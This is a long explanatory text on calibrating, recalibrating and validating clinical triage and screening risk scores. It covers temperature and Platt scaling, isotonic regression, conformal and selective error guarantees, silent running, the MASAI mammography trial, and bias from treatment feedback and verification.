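The best value of a is the calibration intercept, which is −0.80 here. It brings the middle group's score to 10.1 percent, which is almost exactly right, but it leaves the high group's score at 64 percent and makes the low group's score less accurate.

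*Temperature scaling* also has one adjustable number, T, but changes the spread of the scores:

logit(new score) = logit(old score) / T

A T above 1 moves every score towards 50 percent, and a T below 1 moves every score away from it. The best-fitting T for these patients is 1.17, which raises all scores below 50 percent. This corrects the low group but makes the middle group's calibration worse, raising its score from 20 to 23.4 percent.

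Developers mostly use temperature scaling for confidence over several possible answers. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives three urgency levels the probabilities 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, a T of 2 turns them into 0.676, 0.176 and 0.148. The first level is still the top answer, so accuracy can't change. Delaunay found decision models that were slightly underconfident on triage notes, with calibration errors of 0.073 to 0.108, and scaling after training corrected the underconfidence.

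A correction with both an intercept and a slope is often called *Platt scaling*:

logit(new score) = a + b × logit(old score)

The equation that measures weak calibration is used here to adjust the scores. With a = −1.28 and b = 0.58, the adjusted scores for the three groups are 1.9, 11.1 and 38.3 percent. These are close to the true rates, but no choice of a and b can match all three. Between the low and middle groups, the old scores rise by 3.21 on the log-odds scale and the true rates by 1.69, so the slope b would have to be 0.53. Between the middle and high groups, it would have to be 0.65.

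*Isotonic regression* requires only that the new score never falls as the old one rises, instead of fitting a straight line. Of the mappings that meet this condition, it picks the one with the smallest sum of (outcome − new score)². The software starts with the observed rate at each old score and merges neighbouring groups whose rates are out of order. If 6 of 50 patients scoring 20 percent had the event, but only 4 of 50 scoring 25 percent did, both groups would get a new score of 10 percent. In the earlier example, the rates already rise from group to group, so isotonic regression reproduces them exactly.

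| Scores | Low group | Middle group | High group | Escalated at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 2% | 10% | 40% | |
| Tuned model, uncorrected | 1% | 20% | 80% | 200 |
| Intercept shift | 0.45% | 10.1% | 64% | 50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.9% | 23.4% | 76.6% | 200 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.9% | 11.1% | 38.3% | 50 |
| Isotonic regression | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50 |

The intercept shift produces the right number of escalations but leaves the high group's score 24 points too high. A department that shows nurses the percentage shouldn't accept that error, though it might be acceptable where the score is used only to apply the 15 percent threshold.

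### Data for fitting and data for testing

A more flexible correction takes more patients to fit. An intercept shift estimates a single number from all the patients. With the 51 events in the example, the 95 percent interval for that number extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so the correction to a patient's odds could be off by a factor of about 1.5. The interval for the slope in the same patients is 0.45 to 0.71, which at least shows that the scores are too spread out.

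Isotonic regression estimates a separate rate for each step, and the high group has only 50 patients. To estimate that group's 40 percent rate to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 370 patients in the group, or roughly 7,400 arrivals. With a few hundred arrivals, isotonic regression would mostly fit chance variation, and a straight line would be better even though it is slightly wrong.

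Whichever method the hospital picks, it has to test the corrected scores on patients whose data were not used for fitting. On the patients used for fitting, the corrected scores will pass calibration checks even if the original scores were random. After an intercept shift, the ratio of observed to expected events is exactly 1, and after Platt scaling, the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Isotonic regression sets each step to the observed rate, so the ECE is zero when calculated with one bin per step.

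Recalibration should use data from recent, local patients whose outcomes come from the chosen reference standard. If staff treated some of these patients because of their scores, the correction can understate the risk they would have faced without treatment.

### Emergencies in the lowest group

Now suppose a worse update gives ten of the 20 high-group patients who went to intensive care a score of 1 percent, the same as the 800 people in the low group. Everyone else keeps their tuned score.

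| Old score | Patients | Went to intensive care | Score after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 810 | 26 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The corrected scores are perfectly calibrated on these patients, but at the 15 percent threshold the department now escalates 10 of the 51 people who need intensive care, down from 20. None of the four corrections can separate patients who had the same old score or move a lower score above a higher one. The ten emergencies therefore stay at the back of the queue with 800 other people, and a threshold low enough to include them would escalate everyone. The problem does show in the AUC, which falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

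The hospital needs information that the score has lost. It could go back to the old version, ask the vendor to retrain, or add a second check, such as a rule based on vital signs. Fitting a separate correction for each group can also help, because it can change how patients in different groups rank against each other. In the earlier example of 4,000 patients who all scored 5 percent, separate corrections would give 8 percent to those who came by ambulance and 4 percent to those who came on foot. This works only for groups that the hospital can identify and that have enough events of their own.

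An ambiguous question can make a model's confidence scores poorly calibrated. Delaunay asked decision models whether patients needed immediate care, counting only level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index as a yes. Several models also answered yes for urgent patients at levels 2 and 3. When the question specified level 1 and excluded levels 2 to 5, all five models with at least three billion parameters stopped doing this. Their accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points, and their calibration error fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier value. A hospital should rule out an ambiguous question before it fits a correction to the scores.

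### Smart Triage in two Kenyan hospitals

Smart Triage, a risk model developed in Uganda, sorts sick children into emergency, priority and non-urgent groups using nine inputs, including temperature, heart rate, arm circumference and whether the parent is worried. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals. The outcome was admission for more than 24 hours, death soon after admission, or a return or referral within days.

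The model still ranked children well, with AUCs of 0.826 at the first hospital and 0.784 at the second, but its scores were far too high. Kigo and colleagues attributed this to lower admission rates than in Uganda and to fewer children with pallor, a sign of anaemia that is common where malaria spreads. They corrected the scores with an intercept shift of −1.505 at the first hospital and −1.313 at the second, which cut every child's predicted odds to about a quarter of their original value.

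The calibration plots improved at both hospitals after the intercept shift. The fit was still imperfect at the first hospital, where the calibration slope was 0.72, because an intercept shift can't narrow scores that are too spread out. At the second hospital, the slope was already 1.00.

The corrected scores were probably still a little too high on average, because Kigo and colleagues calculated the shift with a shortcut:

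a = logit(observed event rate) − logit(average score)

This is exact only if every child has the same score. For the 1,000 arrivals, it gives −0.45 when the right answer is −0.80. The corrected scores still add up to 62 expected admissions, compared with 51 actual admissions.

After the shift, the original thresholds of 8 and 40 percent would have put far too few children in the upper categories, so the researchers chose new ones.

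| | Hospital 1, before | Hospital 1, after | Hospital 2, before | Hospital 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 8% and 40% | 2.6% and 13% | 8% and 40% | 2.0% and 10.8% |
| Children in the emergency category | 463 | 458 | 135 | 210 |
| With the outcome, in the emergency category | 136 of 226 | 135 of 226 | 41 of 112 | 51 of 112 |
| With the outcome, in the non-urgent category | 17 | 23 | 21 | 18 |

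Recalibration did not change the order of the children's scores. If the researchers had shifted the thresholds by the same amount as the scores, to 1.9 and 12.9 percent at the first hospital and 2.3 and 15.2 percent at the second, every child would have stayed in the same category. They chose other thresholds, and that choice explains all of the differences in the table, where six more sick children were missed at the first hospital and ten more were found at the second. They also chose the thresholds using the same children whose results they report, so the results might be somewhat worse for new patients.

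If a hospital wants to keep the same patients in each category after recalibration, it moves the thresholds along with the scores. If it chose a 15 percent threshold because it will accept 5.7 needless escalations for each justified one, it should keep that threshold and let some patients change category. Kigo and colleagues point out that staff who need only the order of the queue can do without recalibration. They also worry that recalibrating each site separately would hold back adoption, and suggest studying whether the local admission rate could predict the right correction.

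### Letting the system decide some cases

With two thresholds, a system can decide the clear cases and pass the rest to staff. If the department sets them at 5 and 15 percent, then under the corrected scores 800 of the 1,000 arrivals go to the routine queue, 50 go to a senior doctor, and 150 go to a nurse to judge. Under the uncorrected scores, the nurse would have had no patients to judge, since nobody scored between 5 and 15 percent.

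The relative harm of a missed emergency and a needless referral should determine each threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots, whose thresholds are hidden. It queries a model separately for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and for a recommendation. Comparing the answers shows how the model trades one error against the other. Because the method needs only the model's answers, a hospital could repeat it after an update to see whether the threshold has changed.

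A confidence threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.90. Jev, the commercial decision model, got 15 of its 877 accepted answers wrong (1.7 percent), while Solar Decide Flash got 96 of 752 wrong (12.8 percent). A vendor that changed the model but kept the threshold could therefore multiply the number of errors that go unreviewed.

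A single model's error rate at the same cut-off can also vary widely between questions. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) reports that the model Tev1's answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were 97.7 percent accurate, and that its overall ECE was only 0.026. But on whether a tumour had invaded bone, its average probability was 0.845 and it was right half the time. A triage department should check its cut-off separately for each of the main presenting complaints.

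The most dangerous errors may fall outside the uncertain middle range of confidence scores. *ELICITED* (2026) tested models on triage conversations built from hospital records and looked at cases recorded as level 1 or 2 that a model had placed at level 4 or 5. It found that a model can make an error this large without a corresponding drop in confidence.

Missing information is another weak point. You et al. found that Jev recognised only 3 of 37 points at which it should have asked for clarification. When they asked it separately whether it had enough information, it caught 36 of the 37, but also raised 53 or 54 false alarms at the other 98 points, depending on the answer format. Deferring whenever Jev said it lacked information would send about two-thirds of all cases to staff.

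### Conformal and selective guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a list that has a known chance of including the right one. The hospital collects n labelled cases and, for each, calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct triage level. To allow a miss rate of α, it sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 10 percent, that is the 90th number. If it is 0.95, the list for each new patient contains every level with a probability of at least 0.05. The patient with probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 gets a list of two levels, so a nurse decides.

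This method guarantees that at least 90 percent of lists will contain the right level, averaged over all patients, but not that 90 percent of single-level lists will be correct. Suppose half the patients get a single level, which is correct for 80 percent of them, and the other half get longer lists that always include the right level. Then 90 percent of all lists contain the right level, but the system is wrong in a fifth of the cases where it decides on a single level.

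*Selective* methods limit the error rate among the cases the system decides. The hospital sets an error limit in advance, tries a series of thresholds on its labelled cases, and counts the mistakes among the cases that pass each one. It then calculates an upper confidence bound for each error rate and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. In the 1,000-arrival example, 16 of the 800 patients sent to the routine queue went to intensive care. The observed error rate is 2 percent and the upper bound is about 3 percent, so the hospital could certify a limit of 5 percent but not 2.5 percent.

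Certifying a lower limit on the error rate among accepted cases requires more labeled cases. To certify a 5 percent limit with 95 percent confidence, a hospital needs at least 59 labeled accepted cases with no errors, and for a 1 percent limit it needs at least 299. If it tests 100 thresholds and applies the standard correction for multiple tests, these minimums rise to 149 and 757.

The upper limit on a system's error rate also depends on which bound is used. *ConfTriage* uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the combined error of its language model and its specialist model at a fixed threshold. For zero errors in 1,000 cases, the simplest form of the inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9 percent, while an exact binomial calculation gives 0.3 percent. This gap casts doubt on the paper's description of its bound as the tightest possible without assumptions about the data.

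Some guarantees hold only on average over the many sets of labelled cases a hospital might have drawn. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested systems that judge from surgical video whether a surgeon has a safe view before cutting. One conformal method protected each group of videos on average, but it exceeded at least one of its limits in 19 to 32 percent of resampled calibrations. A stricter rule, certified to hold with high probability, confirmed fewer of the safe views in time (6 of 62, compared with 11). The stricter kind of guarantee is the relevant one for a hospital that will fit its thresholds once and then rely on them.

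### Why a new model or a new site voids the guarantee

All these methods assume that the labelled cases and the future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that if they were shuffled together, there would be no statistical way to tell them apart. The methods assume nothing about how the model works, so they work on a vendor's product without access to its code. But if the model, the patients or the labels change, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

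In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) used 3,000 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to set two thresholds for an existing model for detecting bleeding and other major abnormalities on head CT scans. The system classified scans scoring above the upper threshold as positive and those below the lower one as negative, and abstained on the rest. The thresholds were intended to make at least 90 percent of positive calls and at least 95 percent of negative calls correct.

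On other scans from the same collection, one version of the method was right on 91.4 percent of its positive calls and 94.7 percent of its negative calls, and it abstained on 4.8 percent of scans. On a second set of 827 scans, it was right on 97.9 percent of positive calls but only 89.3 percent of negative calls. The other 10.7 percent of scans called negative had an abnormality, which is more than twice the allowed share.

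The hospital, model and thresholds were the same for both sets. The researchers blame the labels. Software had extracted the first set's labels from radiology reports, and a neuroradiologist had checked them. For the second set, a senior neuroradiologist had examined every scan and probably missed fewer abnormalities. The thresholds had been certified against the first set's labels, which were the weaker reference standard. Rules that a neuroradiologist had written by hand didn't transfer well either. Their positive calls were right 92 percent of the time on one set and 70 percent on the other.

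Tuning breaks exchangeability even if the patients stay the same, because the labelled cases carry scores from the old version. A change that leaves the model's weights alone can have the same effect. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), several copies of a language model answered medical questions, then consulted each other and answered again. On one set of exam questions, they were unanimous on 56 to 90 percent of questions before consulting and on 84 to 97 percent afterwards, while the accuracy of the unanimous answers fell by 2 to 9 percentage points. A hospital that referred every split vote to a doctor would have referred fewer cases after this change and let more errors through.

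The safest response to a voided guarantee is to stop automatic decisions until the hospital has recertified the system. The protocol in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) includes this requirement. The hospital fixes its limits before deployment, and clinicians review every case if neither of two ways of ranking cases by confidence passes certification.

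### How many local labels a certificate costs

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied what certification requires, using five open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. They varied the number of locally labelled questions and measured the share of answers a hospital could accept without review at error limits of 20, 10 and 5 percent.

Thresholds chosen without a confidence limit often allowed too many errors. When the researchers took the most permissive threshold with an observed error of at most 20 percent, the error on new questions exceeded 20 percent in 409 of 778 trials. Certified thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 210, with an error of 20.3 percent. A fixed cut-off of 0.8, which needs no labels, failed in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, method and dataset where it accepted anything.

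With 250 labels or fewer, no certificate covered all five models together at any of the limits. The researchers compared two ways to use 1,000 labels on questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. At the 20 percent limit, using every label to set the threshold for an existing confidence score certified 6.8 percent of answers. Using half to retrain the score and half to set the threshold certified 37.6 percent. On pathology images, the first method certified nothing, and the second certified 11.4 percent with 2,500 labels.

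Retraining isn't always the better use of labels. Qwen3-VL-8B already had a good confidence score. Using all 500 labels to set the threshold certified 48.7 percent of its answers, while using half of them for retraining certified 5.1 percent. A low ECE didn't mean that more answers could be certified. In the scan dataset, the score with the lowest ECE (3.1 percent) certified 7.6 percent of answers. Two simple token-based scores certified more, although they weren't probabilities.

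None of the 462 attempts passed at the 5 percent limit. These models answered only 31 to 72 percent of questions correctly, so a more accurate triage model might do better. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) certified its overall claims at 5 percent on two of three clinical datasets, but on none at 1 percent. On its skin-lesion images, the overall claim passed, but a separate claim about one type of cancer did not.

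The labels also have to be independent. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each question, and when they treated those answers as separate evidence, one score's certified share rose from 6.0 to 26.9 percent and its threshold broke the 20 percent limit. Counting repeat visits by the same patient as independent could mislead a hospital in the same way. Another language model had marked the answers right or wrong, so the certificates do not show whether a clinician would agree.

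### A test of 16 decision models

*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, November 2026) is the largest triage study of deferral so far. It tested 16 decision models, two of them proprietary, on 233 synthetic cases and 10,000 real ones from people seeking advice, in 163,728 assessments. The best models triaged 72.1 percent of the synthetic cases correctly. On the real cases, the highest agreement between a model and an existing triage algorithm was 56.1 percent, but this doesn't show which was correct when they disagreed.

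The models did better at the narrower task of spotting emergencies early. The best one had an AUC of 0.87 using only a person's demographics, main complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs. At an error margin of 5 percent, it could classify about half of users as emergencies or non-emergencies. Bontrup concludes that decision models shouldn't replace triage engines but could shorten symptom assessments, with an error margin chosen for each setting.

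How safe that would be depends on which errors make up the 5 percent. If the 5 percent is the share of early decisions that are wrong, then for 10,000 users the model would make about 5,000 early decisions and up to 250 errors. If most of those errors were needless referrals, they would crowd emergency departments. If most were missed emergencies, and 500 of the 10,000 users had an emergency, the model could turn away up to half of those 500 while staying within its margin. A service that uses such a rule should therefore set a separate limit on the share of emergencies it misses.

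## Prospective validation

A hospital sets thresholds and certifies error limits using labelled cases from the past. *Prospective validation* tests a frozen score on patients who arrive after the test begins, so it can detect changes in equipment, patients and record-keeping that old data don't contain.

Prospective validation has three main designs. In *silent running*, the model scores live cases but staff don't see its output. In *observational deployment*, staff see and use the score, and researchers record what happens. In a *randomised trial*, researchers randomise whether the score influences a patient's care.

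| Design | Do staff see the score? | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | No | Does the score still match outcomes on live data? | Would staff follow it? |
| Observational deployment | Yes | Do staff act on it? | Did the score cause any change in outcomes? |
| Randomised trial | For a randomly chosen group | Do patients benefit? | Are the stated probabilities right? |

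In a silent run, researchers compare the score for the man with chest pressure, which the nurse can't see, with what later happens to him. Observational deployment shows whether the nurse moves him to level 2 after seeing the score, and a trial shows whether patients like him do better as a result.

### Google's silent run in the NHS

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on old data and then on live data. The old data were 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1 percent of the women who had cancer or developed it in that time, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. It cleared 94.3 percent of the other women, while the reader cleared 95.2 percent.

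The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 sites in two London services. Over about two months, it scored 9,266 live cases without affecting anyone's care. The team had chosen a threshold for each service from older mammograms, but within two weeks it was clear that both were too low.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
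| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the live data. But the distribution of scores had shifted between 2016 and 2023, so more women scored above the same threshold. Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines and a different mix of cases, and also found that human readers had become more selective. In the old data, the system had already recalled more women on one manufacturer's newer model (10.9 percent) than on the older one (6.3 percent).

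The team wanted the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After the thresholds were reset, service 1 met that target, but at service 2 the AI's rate was still 5.3 points higher.

The team used recall rates because it couldn't wait years for cancer outcomes. Recall rates are a weak substitute for accuracy, since a higher rate would be appropriate if more of the women had cancer. The live cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few for firm conclusions about accuracy. Kelly and colleagues also note that the model's scores weren't perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and that judging the model's stability would require a longer run.

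### An emergency department tool in daily use

Taylor and colleagues did an observational study of the triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe. The tool recommends a triage level, which the nurse can overrule. Three emergency departments in one US health system introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction at each site with the 180 days after.

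Nurses' decisions changed considerably. Besides the rise in levels 4 and 5, the share of visits at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3 to 24.9 percent, but the number of those visits hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after). Total visits grew by about 7,800, and the additional patients may have been less ill, but this could explain only part of the shift. Visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by about 12,400, which is about 4,500 more than the growth in all visits.

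The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of that 19-minute drop to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The staggered start makes this more believable, because a single event such as a wave of covid is unlikely to have caused the same change at three sites on three different dates. However, patients weren't randomly assigned to the tool, and a department that installs new software may reorganise its work at the same time.

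Shorter stays also don't show that the recommendations were right. A tool could shorten stays by moving many patients to the fast track, but send a few emergencies there by mistake. To find such errors, a hospital should record the recommended level, the nurse's level and the outcome for each patient, then have clinicians review the cases where the nurse and the tool disagreed.

### The MASAI trial

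MASAI is stronger evidence of benefit because it was randomised. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on images with higher scores.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
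|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), which found that AI-supported reading detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers, which took longer to count.

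The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20 percent more interval cancers than double reading. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, respectively, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial succeeded. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* makes the stronger claim of "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer in this trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval includes increases of up to 18 percent.

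The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Twenty-three of them were in situ, meaning that they had not invaded the surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous. Reassuringly, the number of low-grade in situ cancers of the most common type didn't rise.

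The evidence also comes from only four sites in southwest Sweden, one type of mammography machine and one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. Larsen and colleagues found that version 2.1 gave many cancers a different score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, planned for such updates by storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers could score them again with later versions. Rescoring would show which known cancers a new version ranks highly, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores.

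### A successful trial doesn't prove calibration

MASAI succeeded even though the scores weren't distributed as intended. The developers had set the software to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level from 1 to 10, but only 7.2 percent scored 10. (The trial papers call this setting "calibrated", but it concerns the share of mammograms at each level, not the probability of cancer.) The scores still ranked women well enough for the task. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in 72.3 per 1,000 women who scored 10, 4.7 per 1,000 who scored 8 or 9, and 0.2 per 1,000 who scored lower.

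A triage system can succeed in a trial even if its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as the right patients score above the threshold. Suppose a department shows nurses only a recommendation to escalate, triggered when the predicted risk reaches 15 percent, and a trial finds that patients benefit. If the software had squared every score and used a threshold of 2.25 percent, the nurses would have seen the same recommendations and the trial would have had the same result. But a patient with a real risk of 40 percent would have had a score of 16 percent. If the department later showed nurses the scores, the trial would not be evidence that those scores were accurate.

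Even a calibrated score may not help anyone if nurses already escalate the same patients without it, or if no doctor is free to see them sooner. The benefit also depends on how staff respond to the score. Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists to know the score, expecting them to examine high-scoring mammograms more closely and recall fewer healthy women with low scores. The MASAI trial therefore tested the score, the marks and the radiologists' reactions together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

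### Why a review found no prospective studies

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, none of which was prospective or randomised. Only three reported calibration. Most of the apparent conflict with the evidence above comes from what the reviewers were looking for.

They included only emergency department studies, which excludes MASAI and Google's silent run. Studies also had to report a measure of a model's predictive performance, such as an AUC. An evaluation like Taylor and colleagues', which looked at nurses' decisions and patients' length of stay, could fail that requirement. The broader review by Saleem and colleagues did find some live and prospective testing.

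Mohamed and colleagues seem to have missed at least one eligible study. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025) asked triage nurses at six hospitals to predict whether each patient would be admitted, and compared their predictions with a model's. It appeared several months before the reviewers' search in January 2026. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, the model was right for 85.4 percent of patients and the nurses for 81.6 percent, and combining the two did no better than the model alone.

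But that study was observational, and Taylor and colleagues' was a before-and-after comparison. Neither can replace a randomised trial in emergency departments, so the reviewers' main complaint is still fair. MASAI can't replace one either, because choosing a second reader for a mammogram is a very different task from deciding how long a patient with chest pressure can wait.

### When treatment makes a correct score look wrong

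Once staff act on a score, they can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of deteriorating, and 40 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. The department escalates everyone above 30 percent, and early treatment cuts the number who deteriorate to 20.

A validator who compares the score with the outcomes will find an observed-to-expected event ratio of 0.5 and conclude that the score is twice as high as it should be. Recalibration then lowers the score from 40 to 20 percent. The next 100 such patients fall below the threshold and do not get early treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate.

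| Round | Score | Escalated at 30%? | Patients who deteriorate | Conclusion of a naive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 | The score is twice what it should be |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40 of 100 | The score is half what it should be |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20 of 100 | The score is twice what it should be |

If the hospital keeps recalibrating this way, the score will alternate between 40 and 20 percent, and half of these patients will go without treatment that would have helped them. A larger sample wouldn't prevent this, since the observed rates are correct. The hospital is mistaking the risk with early treatment for the risk without it. A manager planning intensive care beds needs the 20 percent figure, while a nurse deciding whom to escalate needs the 40 percent one.

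Retraining a model on such outcomes has the same effect. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) calls this "naïve updating" and notes that the bias gets worse the more heavily staff intervene. A 2019 US FDA proposal would let developers update models while monitoring their performance. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes that proposal as potentially seriously flawed because of this bias.

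Good calibration after deployment can therefore be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model calibrated both before and after staff start using it either hasn't changed treatment or has changed it only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. In the example, an observed rate that stayed at 40 percent would mean that escalation wasn't helping. The proof doesn't cover other changes over time. If patients also became sicker, that could offset the benefit of treatment and leave the score looking calibrated.

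Measures of how well a model ranks patients can also mislead. Suppose doctors withhold intensive care from patients with a high predicted risk of death because they expect it to be futile. If some of those patients would have survived with intensive care, their deaths make the model appear to separate survivors from non-survivors better than before. The same paper warns against taking good discrimination after deployment as a sign of safety.

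### How to estimate risk without early treatment

Running a score silently before a hospital first uses it avoids the problem, because the score can't influence treatment. Staff still treat patients who look ill, so the run measures risk under ordinary care, which is the relevant comparison for a new tool.

After tuning, silent running is less reliable if staff can still see the old version's scores. Suppose both versions correctly give 100 patients a 40 percent risk of deteriorating without escalation. Staff escalate them because of the old version's score, and only 20 deteriorate. The new version's estimate then looks twice as high as it should be, although nobody has seen it. To avoid this, the hospital would have to hide both versions' scores during the silent period. If nurses wouldn't have escalated any of these patients without a score, 20 more of every 100 who arrived in that period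 would deteriorate.

The hospital could instead hide the score for a random share of patients, called a *hold-out set*, and compare them with the rest. Both groups arrive over the same period, so a change in season or staffing can't explain a difference between them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* points out that this works like a clinical trial and that it also shows whether displaying the score helps.

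Prospective validation harms some of the hold-out patients. A hospital needs about 92 of them to estimate a 40 percent risk to within 10 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from the 30 percent threshold. On average, 18 of these 92 would deteriorate because they weren't treated early. But a mistaken recalibration would harm 20 in every 100 such patients until somebody noticed. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* similarly argues that a hold-out set confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, while the alternatives spread it across the whole population.

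That argument doesn't settle whether it is right to put those 92 people at a disadvantage. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that the answer depends on the setting, and that more accurate scores for everyone else may not justify a hold-out set, especially without informed consent. The paper also stresses that a hospital has to choose between a hold-out set, a naive update and no update, and that each has risks.

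A hold-out set is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the score helps, or when its patients still receive good standard care. MASAI met both conditions, and every woman in its control group got the usual two readers. The invitation told women about the trial and let them opt out, and 172 of 106,106 did. In the example of the 100 patients, the hospital already knows that early treatment halves deterioration, so hiding the score would be much harder to justify.

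The third option is to estimate the untreated risk from existing data. If an earlier trial showed that early treatment multiplies the risk by 0.5, the hospital can divide the observed rate by that number:

risk without early treatment = 20% / 0.5 = 40%

No patient has to give up treatment, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect. If the true multiplier could be between 0.4 and 0.8, the untreated risk could be between 50 and 25 percent, so it is unclear whether these patients belong above the 30 percent threshold.

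The hospital might also compare treated patients with similar patients who missed early treatment, perhaps because the department was full. This works only if the records show why some were treated and others weren't. If nurses gave the last free beds to whoever looked sickest, the untreated patients were healthier to begin with, and their outcomes would make the risk seem too low.

### Verification bias

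*Verification bias* arises when the confidence score, or a judgement related to it, determines who gets the test that shows whether they have the disease. In mammography, for example, the score can affect whether a woman's cancer is found, although it can't change whether she had cancer on the day of her scan.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 60 of the 200 with high scores and 20 of the 800 with low scores have the disease, so the score's sensitivity is 60/80, or 75 percent. If only high scorers get the confirming test and the validator counts everyone else as healthy, sensitivity appears to be 100 percent, and the disease rate among low scorers appears to be zero instead of 2.5 percent. A hospital that recalibrated on these data would wrongly tell its staff that a low score rules out the disease.

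In Google's study, the AI's measured sensitivity fell from 91.3 percent to 54.1 percent when cancers found after the original screening were included. The higher figure leaves out every cancer that the human readers missed, because they decided which women to recall for further tests. The 39-month follow-up added 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next screening, and the AI had flagged about a quarter of each group. The lower figure probably understates the AI's sensitivity, as some of those cancers may not have been visible, or even present, at the original screening.

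The cancer rates by score in MASAI have a milder form of the bias. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, with suspicious areas marked, and radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 7, without marks. Some of the difference in detected cancers may therefore come from the more thorough search at high scores.

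In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high AI score was enough to send a case to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This let the researchers find out whether cases flagged only by the AI were cancers, but cases that neither the radiologists nor the AI flagged still received no further test.

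*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that invited only women with a normal mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9 percent, then randomly assigned some of them to have an MRI. This is a sensible way to test whether extra scans help women with high scores, but nobody with a lower score had an MRI in the trial, so the scans can't show how many cancers the score missed.

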